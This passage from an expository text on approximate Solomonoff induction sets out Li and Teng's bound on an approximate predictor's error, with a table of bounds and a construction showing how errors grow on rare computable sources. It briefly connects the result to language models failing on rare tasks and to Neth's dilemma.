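Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much of M's guarantee an approximation keeps. They take the mixture ξ over computable measures, with weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), and a predictor ρ that approximates it. Averaged over data drawn from ξ, the relative entropy of ξ and ρ over the whole sequence is at most η bits. They prove that ρ's expected sum of squared errors on any computable source μ is at most about

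1.1 · (K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ))).

The second term grows extremely fast. The table gives the bounds for η = 0.001, leaving out machine-dependent constants.

| Complexity of the source | Bound for the exact mixture | Bound for the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.9 | 12 |
| 20 bits | 13.9 | about 1,170 |
| 30 bits | 20.8 | about 1.2 million |

Errors of this order can occur. Suppose ξ gives the opening of some computable sequence a probability of one in a million. After this opening, we can replace the next 1,000 good forecasts with forecasts of one half. Each replacement adds at most one bit of relative entropy if the opening occurs, so together they add at most 0.001 bits on average over data from ξ. But on this sequence, ρ makes 1,000 useless forecasts in a row. Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many sources, the worst approximation has an error of order η · 2^(K(μ)).

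The approximation adds an error only of order η if we instead average over sources by their weights in ξ. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks overall and still fail badly on rare tasks. They also consider tests that give no source more than C times its training weight. The error is then at most of order log C + Cη, which supports adding training data for important but rare tasks.

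Their theorem also bears on Neth's dilemma. A predictor that stays within η bits of ξ over an endless sequence has a finite total error on every computable source, so any two such predictors come to agree under every such source. By Putnam's argument, however, neither of them can be computable. A computable predictor can meet Li and Teng's condition only for a limited number of rounds, after which the theorem does not guarantee that two such predictors will agree.
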